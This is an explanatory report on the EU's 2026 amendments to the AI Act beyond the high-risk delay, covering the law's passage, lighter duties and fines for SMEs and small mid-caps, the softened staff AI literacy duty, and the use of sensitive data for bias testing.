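# The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act beyond the delay of the high-risk rules

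## What is the Digital Omnibus on AI, and how did it become law?

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a set of amendments to the Artificial Intelligence Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, passed the amendments as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and they have been law since 27 July 2026. A regulation directly binds companies and authorities in every member state, so national parliaments did not have to act for the changes to take effect. The EU currently uses "omnibus" to mean a package that simplifies existing legislation in bulk. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has proposed ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming and defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council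 press release that the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reprinted.

The most urgent change was to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI. For sensitive uses such as hiring (Annex III), the rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I), they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

This report covers the amendments other than the delay of the high-risk rules. They give relief to mid-sized companies, add a new ban, and give the Commission a much larger enforcement job. They also change the rules on staff training, the use of sensitive data to test for bias, registration, the marking of AI-generated content, machinery, and testing.

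### How the AI Act works

Most duties under the Act fall on providers or deployers. The European Commission's online *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activities such as asking a chatbot for a recipe at home. So a firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applications is a deployer. A hospital that builds an AI tool for its own wards is both.

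What these companies have to do depends on the risk. Eight practices have been banned for everyone since February 2025. They include social scoring, building face-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils (unless for medical or safety reasons). Police use of live face recognition in public places is also banned, with exceptions such as finding an abducted person. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* now lists nine bans. The 2026 amendments added the ninth, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

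High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. *Article 6*, again in the European Commission's online edition, sets out two routes to that status. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan, and identifying people remotely by their biometric features. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. It applies to an AI system that is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must check the product before sale. AI in a surgical robot is a typical case.

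Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them matters a good deal for the 2026 changes. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act applies directly, in addition to the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, the Act mostly does not apply directly. Its requirements are supposed to reach manufacturers later, through their sector's own legislation.

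An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Under the 2024 text, the provider must document this judgement and register the system in a public EU database. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

A provider that cannot use the exemption has to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and build in human oversight and robustness. Before the system goes on sale, it must also undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. Sometimes the provider can do this assessment alone, and sometimes it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out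 such assessments.

Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The text that the Council of the EU approved in May 2024 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

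The Act treats models separately from systems. A chatbot is a system, while the large language model inside it, which other companies may also build on, is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. The model's provider must document it, give usable information to companies that integrate it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Heavier obligations apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model may belong in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The 2026 amendments did not change any of these duties.

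National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act. In each member state, market surveillance authorities check the AI systems on their market. The AI Office, which is legally the Commission itself, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The 2024 text already made it responsible for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. The amendments make this competence exclusive, with exceptions, and extend it to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

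### Why the Commission wanted changes

The Commission set out its reasons in its draft of 19 November 2025, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It had learned from its consultations that the technical standards for high-risk systems and much of the guidance were not ready. Member states were also slow to designate their supervisory authorities and the bodies that would carry out conformity assessments.

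Standards matter because the Act's high-risk requirements are very general. Article 9, for example, requires that the risk remaining in a system after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical threshold. Harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to turn such phrases into requirements that engineers can test. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Without standards, each provider has to decide alone how to meet the requirements, and the authority may disagree. A provider whose system needs an outside check also has to find a notified body, and there may not be one yet.

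The third reason was cost. In the recitals to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU attribute a "heavier than expected" compliance burden to these delays. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, the Commission put the maximum compliance cost for companies at €10,000 when it first proposed the Act. In a working document accompanying the omnibus, the Commission conceded that several of its original estimates could be too low.

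The Commission was responsible for part of the lateness. The Act gave it until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a consultation on a draft was still open until 23 July 2026. A company trying to find out whether the August rules applied to it would have had only that draft to rely on.

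Late standards and missing authorities are good reasons to postpone the high-risk rules, but they do much less to justify the rest of the package. A missing standard for robustness has no obvious bearing on whether employers should have to train their staff in AI, or on how much a mid-sized company should be fined. The case for changes like these rests on cost and on what companies told the Commission.

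The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a four-week call for evidence that autumn, and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized enterprises. Most respondents to the autumn call supported simplification, but Niestadt reports that the smaller companies asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. NGOs and private citizens disputed the need to move the high-risk dates. The Commission expected savings in the hundreds of millions of euros, but it did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". The bill moves supervision of whole classes of AI systems from national authorities to the EU level, which is hard to describe as a technical change.

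The Commission was also under political pressure to simplify EU law. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed regulatory burden for holding EU companies back, and that November EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission reopened many laws in response, including the AI Act.

### From proposal to law

EU legislation normally needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council. Each settles its own position on the Commission's draft, and then their negotiators work out a common text in meetings called trilogues, with the Commission present. The original AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force (April 2021 to August 2024). The omnibus took eight months, because it had to be in place by 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules would otherwise start to apply.

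The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, according to its *Timeline*. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted a joint report on 18 March. The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, according to the web summary of *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). Talks in late April failed over how to treat AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

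The Parliament and Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May. The Committee of the Regions, which had a right to be consulted, also delivered its opinion on 7 May, presumably too late to affect the outcome. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 13 May. On 2 June the two parliamentary committees backed it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

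The plenary vote on 16 June was less one-sided. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, which were more than a quarter of the total. Employment and social affairs ministers adopted the regulation for the Council in Luxembourg on 29 June, as any group of ministers can pass a text on which the governments already agree. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. An urgency clause brought it into force three days later, on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

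The final law differs from the Commission's draft, so coverage from early 2026 can mislead. The draft would have ended the requirement that providers register Annex III systems they consider exempt. The final law keeps the requirement but shortens the form. The Commission also wanted to move the duty to promote AI literacy (staff knowledge of AI) from companies to itself and the member states, but the law keeps a more softly worded duty on companies. The EU's data protection authorities had objected to both proposals in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, as had consumer and civil society groups.

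Other parts of the law were not in the draft at all. The Parliament and the Council added the ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, following a scandal involving the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. They also added changes to the EU's machinery regulation, which is why the law amends three regulations where the proposal amended two. (The third is the regulation on civil aviation, where the changes are minor.)

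The law gives member states until 2 August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision. The Council of the EU's chronology wrongly lists the deadline as 2 December 2027.

### The other digital omnibus

On the day it proposed the AI amendments, the Commission published a second bill, which would change EU rules on personal data, non-personal data and cybersecurity. The AI bill is officially called the "Digital Omnibus on AI" and the second bill the "Digital Omnibus", but journalists have used the shorter name for either. EU institutions call the two bills together "Omnibus VII".

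The data bill is the more contentious on privacy because it would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Shortly before publication, a coalition of civil society organisations and trade unions called on the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the GDPR. The Parliament and the Council dealt with the AI bill first because of the August deadline. The data bill was still a proposal when the Council adopted the AI amendments on 29 June 2026, which do not change the text of the GDPR.

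## Which companies get lighter duties and lower fines because of their size?

Since 2024, the AI Act has favoured small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), mainly through simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The 2026 amendments expand this treatment somewhat for SMEs and extend part of it to small mid-caps, a new class of companies that have outgrown the SME limits but are still far from being multinationals. Small mid-caps can now document high-risk systems on a simplified form, and they face much lower maximum fines for most breaches. The full maximum still applies if they do something the Act bans.

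The Act applies to companies of every size. A firm with eight employees that sells CV-sorting software has to meet the same high-risk requirements as a firm with 80,000. Size affects only how a company may document its compliance and how much an authority can fine it.

### The size limits

Both definitions come from European Commission recommendations. A recommendation does not normally bind anyone, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) wrote them into Article 3 of the AI Act, so here they have legal force. The 2024 text used the term SME without defining it in that article. (Readers who want to compare the wording can use Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked in colour.)

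The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) sets the size limits for SMEs. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets those for small mid-caps.

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
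| Small enterprise | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A company has to stay within the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. The Commission's reason was that trading companies naturally have a higher turnover than manufacturers. The limits for small mid-caps are three times those for medium-sized companies.

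AI developers often raise a lot of money before they earn much, and they can still qualify as SMEs because a company needs to meet only one of the limits on turnover and balance sheet. For example, a developer with 200 staff, a turnover of €40 million and €1 billion of investors' money in the bank is an SME, unless its ownership disqualifies it.

A company has to count the staff and turnover of its group as well as its own. If one company controls another, for example through a majority of the votes, the two are "linked" and all of their staff and turnover count together, so a 60-person subsidiary of a large technology group is not an SME. A holding of 25% or more without control makes them "partners", and the figures count in proportion to the holding. A company that crosses a limit changes class only if it stays on the other side for two accounting periods in a row.

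Investors can change a start-up's size category. Under the 2003 rules, a venture capital fund can hold 25% or more of a start-up without counting as a partner, but if it controls the start-up, every other company it controls counts towards the start-up's size. The 2025 rules for small mid-caps are more generous. Their recitals, in Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), a page from a Norwegian database of EU law, leave out funds that keep separate accounts and have a strategy to exit the company. A 40-person start-up under a fund's control could therefore fail the SME test but still qualify as a small mid-cap. It would then get the reliefs for companies of up to 749 people, but not the fuller set for SMEs.

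The Commission expected the new class of small mid-caps to contain nearly 38,000 companies, according to *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, Portugal Global. EUbusiness reports that the EU has 43,420 large companies, meaning those above the SME limits. About seven in eight of them therefore become small mid-caps, and only some 5,400 companies out of almost 26 million remain too big for any relief. These figures cover every sector, and presumably only a small minority of the 38,000 will ever sell a high-risk AI system.

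Omnibus IV, a separate simplification package, would add a second definition of the small mid-cap to EU law. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the package in June 2026. They raised the limits to fewer than 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, as Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026) reports. The Parliament adopted the regulation on 24 November by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*, and the Council had yet to formally adopt it.

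The higher size limits for small mid-caps do not apply to the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a note on the agreed texts, lists the laws that the package amends, which include the GDPR and the rules on batteries but not the AI Act. A company with 900 employees will therefore be a small mid-cap for its GDPR records but a large company for its AI fines. Coverage of small mid-caps from the second half of 2026 often gives only the higher limits, which are wrong for the AI Act.

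### Simpler documentation and quality management

The provider of a high-risk system has to write technical documentation before selling it. Annex IV lists the contents, including what the system is for, how the provider built and tested it, what data it used and how people can oversee it. Under the 2024 version of Article 11, SMEs could supply this information in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission was to design for small companies and microenterprises. The final law also lets small mid-caps use the form and requires the Commission to design it for them as well. The proposal was almost identical on this point.

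Notified bodies must accept the form. Without that rule, an assessor could ask for the full documentation anyway, and few providers would want to argue with the body whose approval they need. The form is optional, but a company that wants to simplify its documentation must use it rather than its own short version.

Because the form is now open to larger companies, a two-person start-up and a manufacturer with 700 employees will fill in the same document. If the Commission makes it detailed enough for the manufacturer, it may be too much work for the start-up.

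Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. Under the 2024 text, every provider already had to do this in proportion to the size of its organisation. The final law, like the proposal, adds that this holds "in particular" for SMEs and small mid-caps. I don't expect that to change much in practice, because a 500-person company could already have argued for procedures suited to its size.

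 The words mainly give such a company a firmer footing if a notified body asks for more.

Article 63 allows some providers to meet certain parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. The Commission's guidelines are to specify which parts. Under the 2024 text, only microenterprises qualified, so a firm lost this option on reaching ten employees. The final law extends it to all SMEs, which can have up to 249 employees, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises.

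The Commission's draft had dropped that condition, but the Parliament and the Council restored it. The condition excludes some small companies. For example, a 30-person start-up in which a carmaker holds 25% of the shares has a partner enterprise, so it cannot use Article 63, even if it still counts as an SME for everything else. If a venture capital fund held the same 25%, the start-up would normally qualify.

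Small mid-caps (SMCs) cannot use the simplified quality management in Article 63, which the final law limits to SMEs. The proposal was confusing on this point because the European Commission's explanatory memorandum included plans for guidelines on simplified quality management open to "SMEs and SMCs", while its draft of the article covered only SMEs.

These paperwork reliefs have no practical effect yet. Articles 11 and 17 are among the postponed high-risk rules, so no provider needs the form before 2 December 2027.

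### Sandboxes, advice and other small advantages

If the AI Office sets up its own regulatory sandbox, it must give priority to SMEs and small mid-caps. The proposal gave priority only to SMEs. In the national sandboxes, only SMEs still have priority, because the amendments did not change Article 62. That article also entitles SMEs, but not small mid-caps, to lower fees for conformity assessments, in proportion to their size.

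Several other provisions now mention small mid-caps alongside SMEs, as they did in the proposal. National authorities may offer small mid-caps advice, and the Commission must pay particular attention to their needs when it writes guidelines. The AI Office and the member states must consider those needs when they encourage voluntary codes of conduct. These provisions are instructions to officials, and a company could probably not enforce much under them. The strongest is in Article 99, which requires member states to take account of a small mid-cap's interests and economic viability when they impose penalties.

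### How much lower are the fines?

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each of them both a fixed amount and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover:

- €35 million or 7% for banned practices, such as social scoring
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency duties
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

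The maximum fine for a large company is a fixed amount or a percentage of its turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME it is whichever is lower, as was already the case in the 2024 Act. The final law adds a paragraph 6a that gives small mid-caps the lower figure too, but only for the €15 million and €7.5 million levels. The Commission had proposed this for all three levels.

Take a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million. Its maximum fines under the three texts are as follows.

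| Breach | 2024 text | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million | €8.4 million | €35 million |
| Most other breaches | €15 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

An SME with a turnover of €40 million faces a maximum fine of €2.8 million for a banned practice, €1.2 million for most other breaches and €400,000 for misleading information. The small mid-cap has three times the turnover, and its maximum fine is three times as high for most breaches but more than twelve times as high for a banned practice.

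These are maximums, and authorities can fine less. The same maximums apply when the AI Office imposes fines itself. A company fined as a provider of general-purpose AI models gets no reduction for its size. Article 101 sets the maximum for these providers at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and the amendments did not change it.

Under the new paragraph, the maximum fine for most breaches jumps when a company outgrows the small mid-cap class, rather than when it stops being an SME. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 million hires enough people to stop being an SME. Under the 2024 text, its maximum fine for most breaches rose tenfold, from €1.5 million to €15 million. Now the maximum stays at €1.5 million and grows with turnover until the company outgrows the small mid-cap class. If its turnover is €150 million at that point, the maximum roughly triples, from €4.5 million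 to €15 million. The maximum for banned practices still rises from €3.5 million to €35 million when the company with a turnover of €50 million stops being an SME.

The recitals do not explain why the Parliament and the Council left banned practices out. One plausible reason is that the case for relief rests on administrative burden, and a company needs very little administration to refrain from social scoring. But the same reasoning would apply to SMEs, which keep their lower maximum fine. That lower maximum could matter for the new ban on sexual deepfakes, since the companies behind "nudification" apps may well be very small. A company with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000. Authorities have other tools, including taking the system off the market, and the same conduct may be a crime under national law.

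### Should size matter at all?

The main argument for relief is that an SME faces a sudden increase in obligations when it outgrows its class. According to Portugal Global, the Commission called this a "cliff-edge" that can discourage companies from growing. In the recitals to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU add that small mid-caps tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs, but have similar trouble with administrative burden. The argument has some merit, because much of the cost of documenting a high-risk system is the same however many customers the provider has, so it weighs more on a company with few customers.

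The evidence for a cliff-edge in the AI Act itself is thin, though, because the high-risk rules have been postponed and no company can yet have felt their full effect. The recitals in Europalov also cite a study which found that mid-caps deal better with digitalisation than SMEs do, which gives little reason to offer them more help with a law on software. Business groups had wanted the new class for years. European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* (2026) describes the group as the first organisation at European level to call for one. According to EUbusiness, microenterprises instead wanted lawmakers to set objectives and trust entrepreneurs to decide how to meet them. Requiring anyone who wants to simplify to use a compulsory form does not really meet that request.

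One objection to lighter duties and lower fines for small companies is that the harm an AI system can do does not depend on its provider's headcount. If CV-sorting software wrongly rejects older applicants, they lose the same jobs whether its provider has 40 employees or 4,000. Because software is easy to distribute, a small firm can sell to hundreds of employers. Headcount also does not affect whether the Act classes a system as high-risk.

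Smaller companies may comply in simpler ways, but they must still protect people to the same standard. Article 17 requires all providers, whatever their size, to respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". Article 63 sets a similar condition, and the simplified form must still cover the elements in Annex IV.

This answer is fairly convincing for the fines. A €15 million fine would cost the company in the example 12.5% of its annual turnover, while a very large company would pay at most 3% of its turnover for the same breach. Paragraph 6a removes that disadvantage, and a fine of 3% should still be a substantial penalty.

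The argument is less convincing for the paperwork. If a smaller company must be just as rigorous, it has to do most of the same testing and risk management, so a shorter form will save it only some of the writing. If the company saves much more than that, it has probably left out something an assessor would have wanted to see. For SMEs, much will depend on the Commission's guidelines under Article 63, which have to identify parts of a quality management system that a company with 200 employees can simplify without making its product less safe.

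## What must employers do about staff knowledge of AI?

Any organisation that develops AI systems or uses them professionally has to help its staff understand them. This duty, in Article 4 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025 to organisations of every size, whatever the risk level of their systems. Under the 2026 amendments, organisations must still take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

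The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. For example, an employee has some AI literacy if they know that a chatbot can invent court rulings and look up any ruling it cites before relying on it.

| | 2024 text | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Providers and deployers | The Commission and member states | Providers and deployers |
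| What they must do | Take measures to ensure literacy | Encourage companies to act | Take measures to support the development of literacy |
| Level that staff must reach | "Sufficient" | None that binds a company | None that a company must guarantee for any individual |
| Role of public authorities under Article 4 | None | Encouragement | Support, practical examples and recommendations |

### From "ensure" to "support"

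The 2024 wording required companies to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" a sufficient level of AI literacy (Springlex, *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024). An authority could therefore ask whether employees knew enough for their work and, if not, whether the company had done its best. Under the final law, the question is whether the company took suitable measures. *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers, describes the new rule as a duty about means rather than results.

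That description slightly exaggerates the change, because the 2024 text already excused a company that had tried hard and failed. It also did not require employers to test anyone, according to guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. A company that took the old duty seriously can probably carry on as before.

The loss of the words "best extent" may matter more, because the final law does not specify how much effort a company has to make. Just emailing everyone a link to the same ten-minute video would probably not be enough if the staff do very different things with AI, since the measures must take account of what people already know and what they use AI for. But an authority would now find it harder to show that a modest, sensible effort was too little.

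The new sentence on literacy levels is also fairly narrow. It means a company does not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy for "any individual". If a whole department misunderstands the system it operates, the company may still struggle to explain how its measures were supposed to help.

### Who needs training, and how much?

The duty covers a company's staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator that supervises the Act, gives contractors and service providers as examples. The Commission's 2025 interpretation also included clients. Travers Smith's *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, a law firm's commentary, calls this perhaps surprising, since a client does not normally use AI on its supplier's behalf.

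Freelancers who use AI professionally are deployers, and Clemens argues that they therefore have the duty under Article 4 too. But the duty concerns a deployer's staff and people acting on its behalf, and someone who works alone has neither. Freelancers may still need to show AI skills if their clients ask for proof. People affected by a system, such as job applicants whose CVs it sorts, have no right to training under Article 4.

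A company choosing its measures must take into account its staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. The amendments did not change this list. A bank clerk who relies on AI to assess loan applications therefore needs to learn more than a copywriter who uses it to draft slogans, even if the clerk is better with computers. DLA Piper (2025) drew the same distinction under the old text, saying that high-risk systems call for tailored training while basic text generation generally needs less.

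Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief, turns these factors into three tiers:

- All relevant staff and contractors learn what AI is, which systems the organisation uses and what can go wrong, including fabricated answers and leaks of personal data.
- People whose job requires an AI system also learn its limits and how to check its output.
- People who operate or oversee high-risk systems learn to recognise malfunctions and bias, and when to override the system.

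The tiers are a non-binding proposal. For the top tier, Interface recommends a documented competence assessment at least once a year, which is more than Article 4 requires.

Article 26 separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The amendments did not change that requirement, but it is one of the postponed high-risk rules. Until it applies, the only staff training rule for an employer that sorts CVs with AI is the softened Article 4.

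### Should companies have a duty at all?

The Commission wanted to end companies' AI literacy duty altogether. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU kept the duty but adopted much of the Commission's reasoning. In the recitals, they argue that a strict obligation to ensure literacy does not suit every type of company and adds to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller ones. They refer to data on this burden but give no figures.

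Much of the burden probably came from uncertainty. The 2024 text required no course, test or certificate, but it also didn't define a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, and Clemens notes that a training industry formed in response. A small firm that cannot tell how much training is enough may well buy more than it needs. Literacy was also hard to measure. Interface cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that researchers had built the validated tests for students and general populations, and had tested few of them beyond basic validity.

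These are good reasons to drop the required level, but weaker reasons to drop the duty itself. The complaint that the duty treated all companies alike is an even weaker reason, because the 2024 text already let each company adapt its measures to its staff and systems.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Parliament rejected the Commission's approach in its March 2026 position. Data protection authorities and civil society groups had already done so. The problem with mere encouragement is that companies can ignore it. Under the proposal, an employer that gave its staff a powerful system and no guidance would not have breached Article 4.

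*AI literacy is not a luxury*, a commentary from the European Policy Centre think tank, argues that enforcement after the fact cannot replace an informed public. It notes that at least 20% of EU firms already use AI while nearly half the population lacks basic digital skills, and it points to the thousands of people who used Grok to "nudify" images of women and children. The Grok case is a poor argument for this duty, because Article 4 has never covered people using a chatbot in their private lives. The figures are more relevant, since the duty reaches many more workplaces each year. Eurostat data in Interface's brief show that among firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

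According to Interface, no other jurisdiction imposes a binding duty of this kind across the whole economy. The United Kingdom aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 with companies such as Google and Microsoft, and the United States promotes AI literacy through schools and apprenticeships without requiring employers to take part. The Commission's draft would have brought the EU close to these approaches.

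The compromise gives each side part of what it wanted. Small firms get a duty with no required level of staff knowledge, and the Commission and member states must help companies meet it, "in particular SMEs". (The provision does not mention small mid-caps.) These firms may not save much time, though, since they still have to plan and hold the training. The critics kept a duty that binds every company and that authorities can enforce, but they lost the standard for judging the result. A company can now comply with training that teaches its staff very little, provided the training was a reasonable choice.

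### What the Commission and the AI Board must produce

The final law requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. They must appear on the single information platform, an official website where companies can look up the Act and check which duties apply to them. The European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, must adopt recommendations that set common objectives. Neither task has a deadline. The recommendations are for the Commission and the governments, so employers will probably get more direct help from the examples.

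The Board does not seem to have adopted its recommendations yet. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that member states presented their work on AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, but it mentions no recommendation. The Board expects to meet again in early March.

The Commission has published some help, though much of it is older than the new duty. The Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* describes a repository of more than 40 literacy initiatives, which the Commission collected from companies and public bodies in surveys that ended in June 2025. A company that copies one of them is not presumed to comply. The Commission also updated its questions and answers on 27 July 2026, the day the amendments took effect. A month later, Interface still listed practical examples among the things policymakers should develop.

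### What a 40-person firm would do

For example, a wholesaler might have 40 employees, 12 of whom use a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters to customers about late deliveries and refunds. The firm is a deployer, and drafting such letters is not a high-risk use. The duty covers those 12 employees and would also cover an agency worker who used the chatbot to write letters for the firm. The other 28 do not need training as long as they do not use AI at work, although under Interface's approach they would still get a basic introduction.

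The Bundesnetzagentur suggests first establishing who uses which system, for what purpose and at what risk. Here the main risks are that the chatbot invents a fact or promises a refund the customer is not owed, and that an employee pastes personal data into it. In updated answers quoted by Clemens, the Commission similarly says that a company whose staff write advertisements or translate texts with ChatGPT should know about risks such as made-up output (hallucination).

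Handing out the manual may not be enough. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, in a version from before the amendments, warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient". A one-hour session with the firm's own letters would be more useful. The twelve employees could look for mistakes in a few drafts and agree on rules, for example that someone checks every amount, date and promise before a letter goes out, that nobody enters customers' names or account details into the chatbot, and that doubtful cases go to a named manager.

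The law does not explicitly require a written record, but the Bundesnetzagentur recommends one. A page or two would do, with:

- the system and what the staff use it for
- the risks the firm identified and why it chose this training
- the date, length and content of the session, and who attended
- when the firm will review it

If the manager spends half a day on preparation and notes, the training will take about 16 hours of work in the first year. The firm needs no certificate, outside course or AI officer. It should review the training when the chatbot or its use changes. For instance, an hour on customer letters will no longer be enough if the manager starts using the chatbot to rank job applicants.

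Suppose one of the twelve later sends a letter with an invented refund promise. Under the 2024 text, an authority might have asked whether that employee's knowledge had ever been sufficient. Under the final law, the mistake does not in itself put the firm in breach of Article 4, and the firm has a record of the sensible measures it took.

### What happens to a company that does nothing?

The EU has set no maximum fine for national authorities to apply when a company neglects staff AI literacy, which Article 4 of the AI Act covers. The maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover applies to the provisions listed in Article 99(4). Article 4 was not on that list in 2024, and the amendments did not add it. The Act's other two maximum fines do not cover it either.

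The duty is still mandatory. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. These can include fines, but also warnings and other non-monetary measures, so the same neglect could lead to a fine in one country and a warning in another. However, the AI Office can apply the €15 million or 3% maximum when a company it supervises breaches any provision, including Article 4.

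National authorities could begin enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's answers as Clemens quotes them. Six days earlier, the softer version had replaced the stricter one, which had been law for almost eighteen months. It is unclear whether an authority could still penalise a company for that earlier period. *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*, a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the Commission did not answer this directly in its original guidance.

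Authorities seem unlikely to pursue companies whose only fault is poor training. Ropes & Gray report that a commissioner from the Irish regulator said the regulator would not enforce the literacy duty as a standalone matter. Travers Smith expect regulators to treat missing training mainly as an aggravating factor when a company breaks another rule, and the Commission considers enforcement more likely when poor training has contributed to an incident. A company may also face claims from people it harms. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it results in harm.

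## When may sensitive personal data be used to find and correct bias?

A company may use data on traits such as ethnicity, religion or health to check an AI system for bias, but only if no other data would work and it meets six conditions. The 2024 text gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Article 4a does not require any of these added groups to test for bias.

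### Why a bias test needs sensitive data

In the recitals to the amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. Such a tool can exclude some groups from a public service even though it is not classed as high-risk.

Suppose a city uses an AI tool for market-stall licences. Officials recheck a year's files by hand and find that the tool wrongly rejected 80 of the 1,000 applicants who met every requirement.

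| Group | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Ethnic minority | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

A qualified minority applicant is four times as likely to lose out. But a city that has never recorded ethnicity can calculate only the 8% in the bottom row, which might look tolerable.

Keeping ethnicity out of the tool's inputs does not solve this. For example, the tool might give lower scores to people who have never held a licence in the city, and recent immigrants seldom have. It would then disadvantage the minority, and the city would have no easy way to notice.

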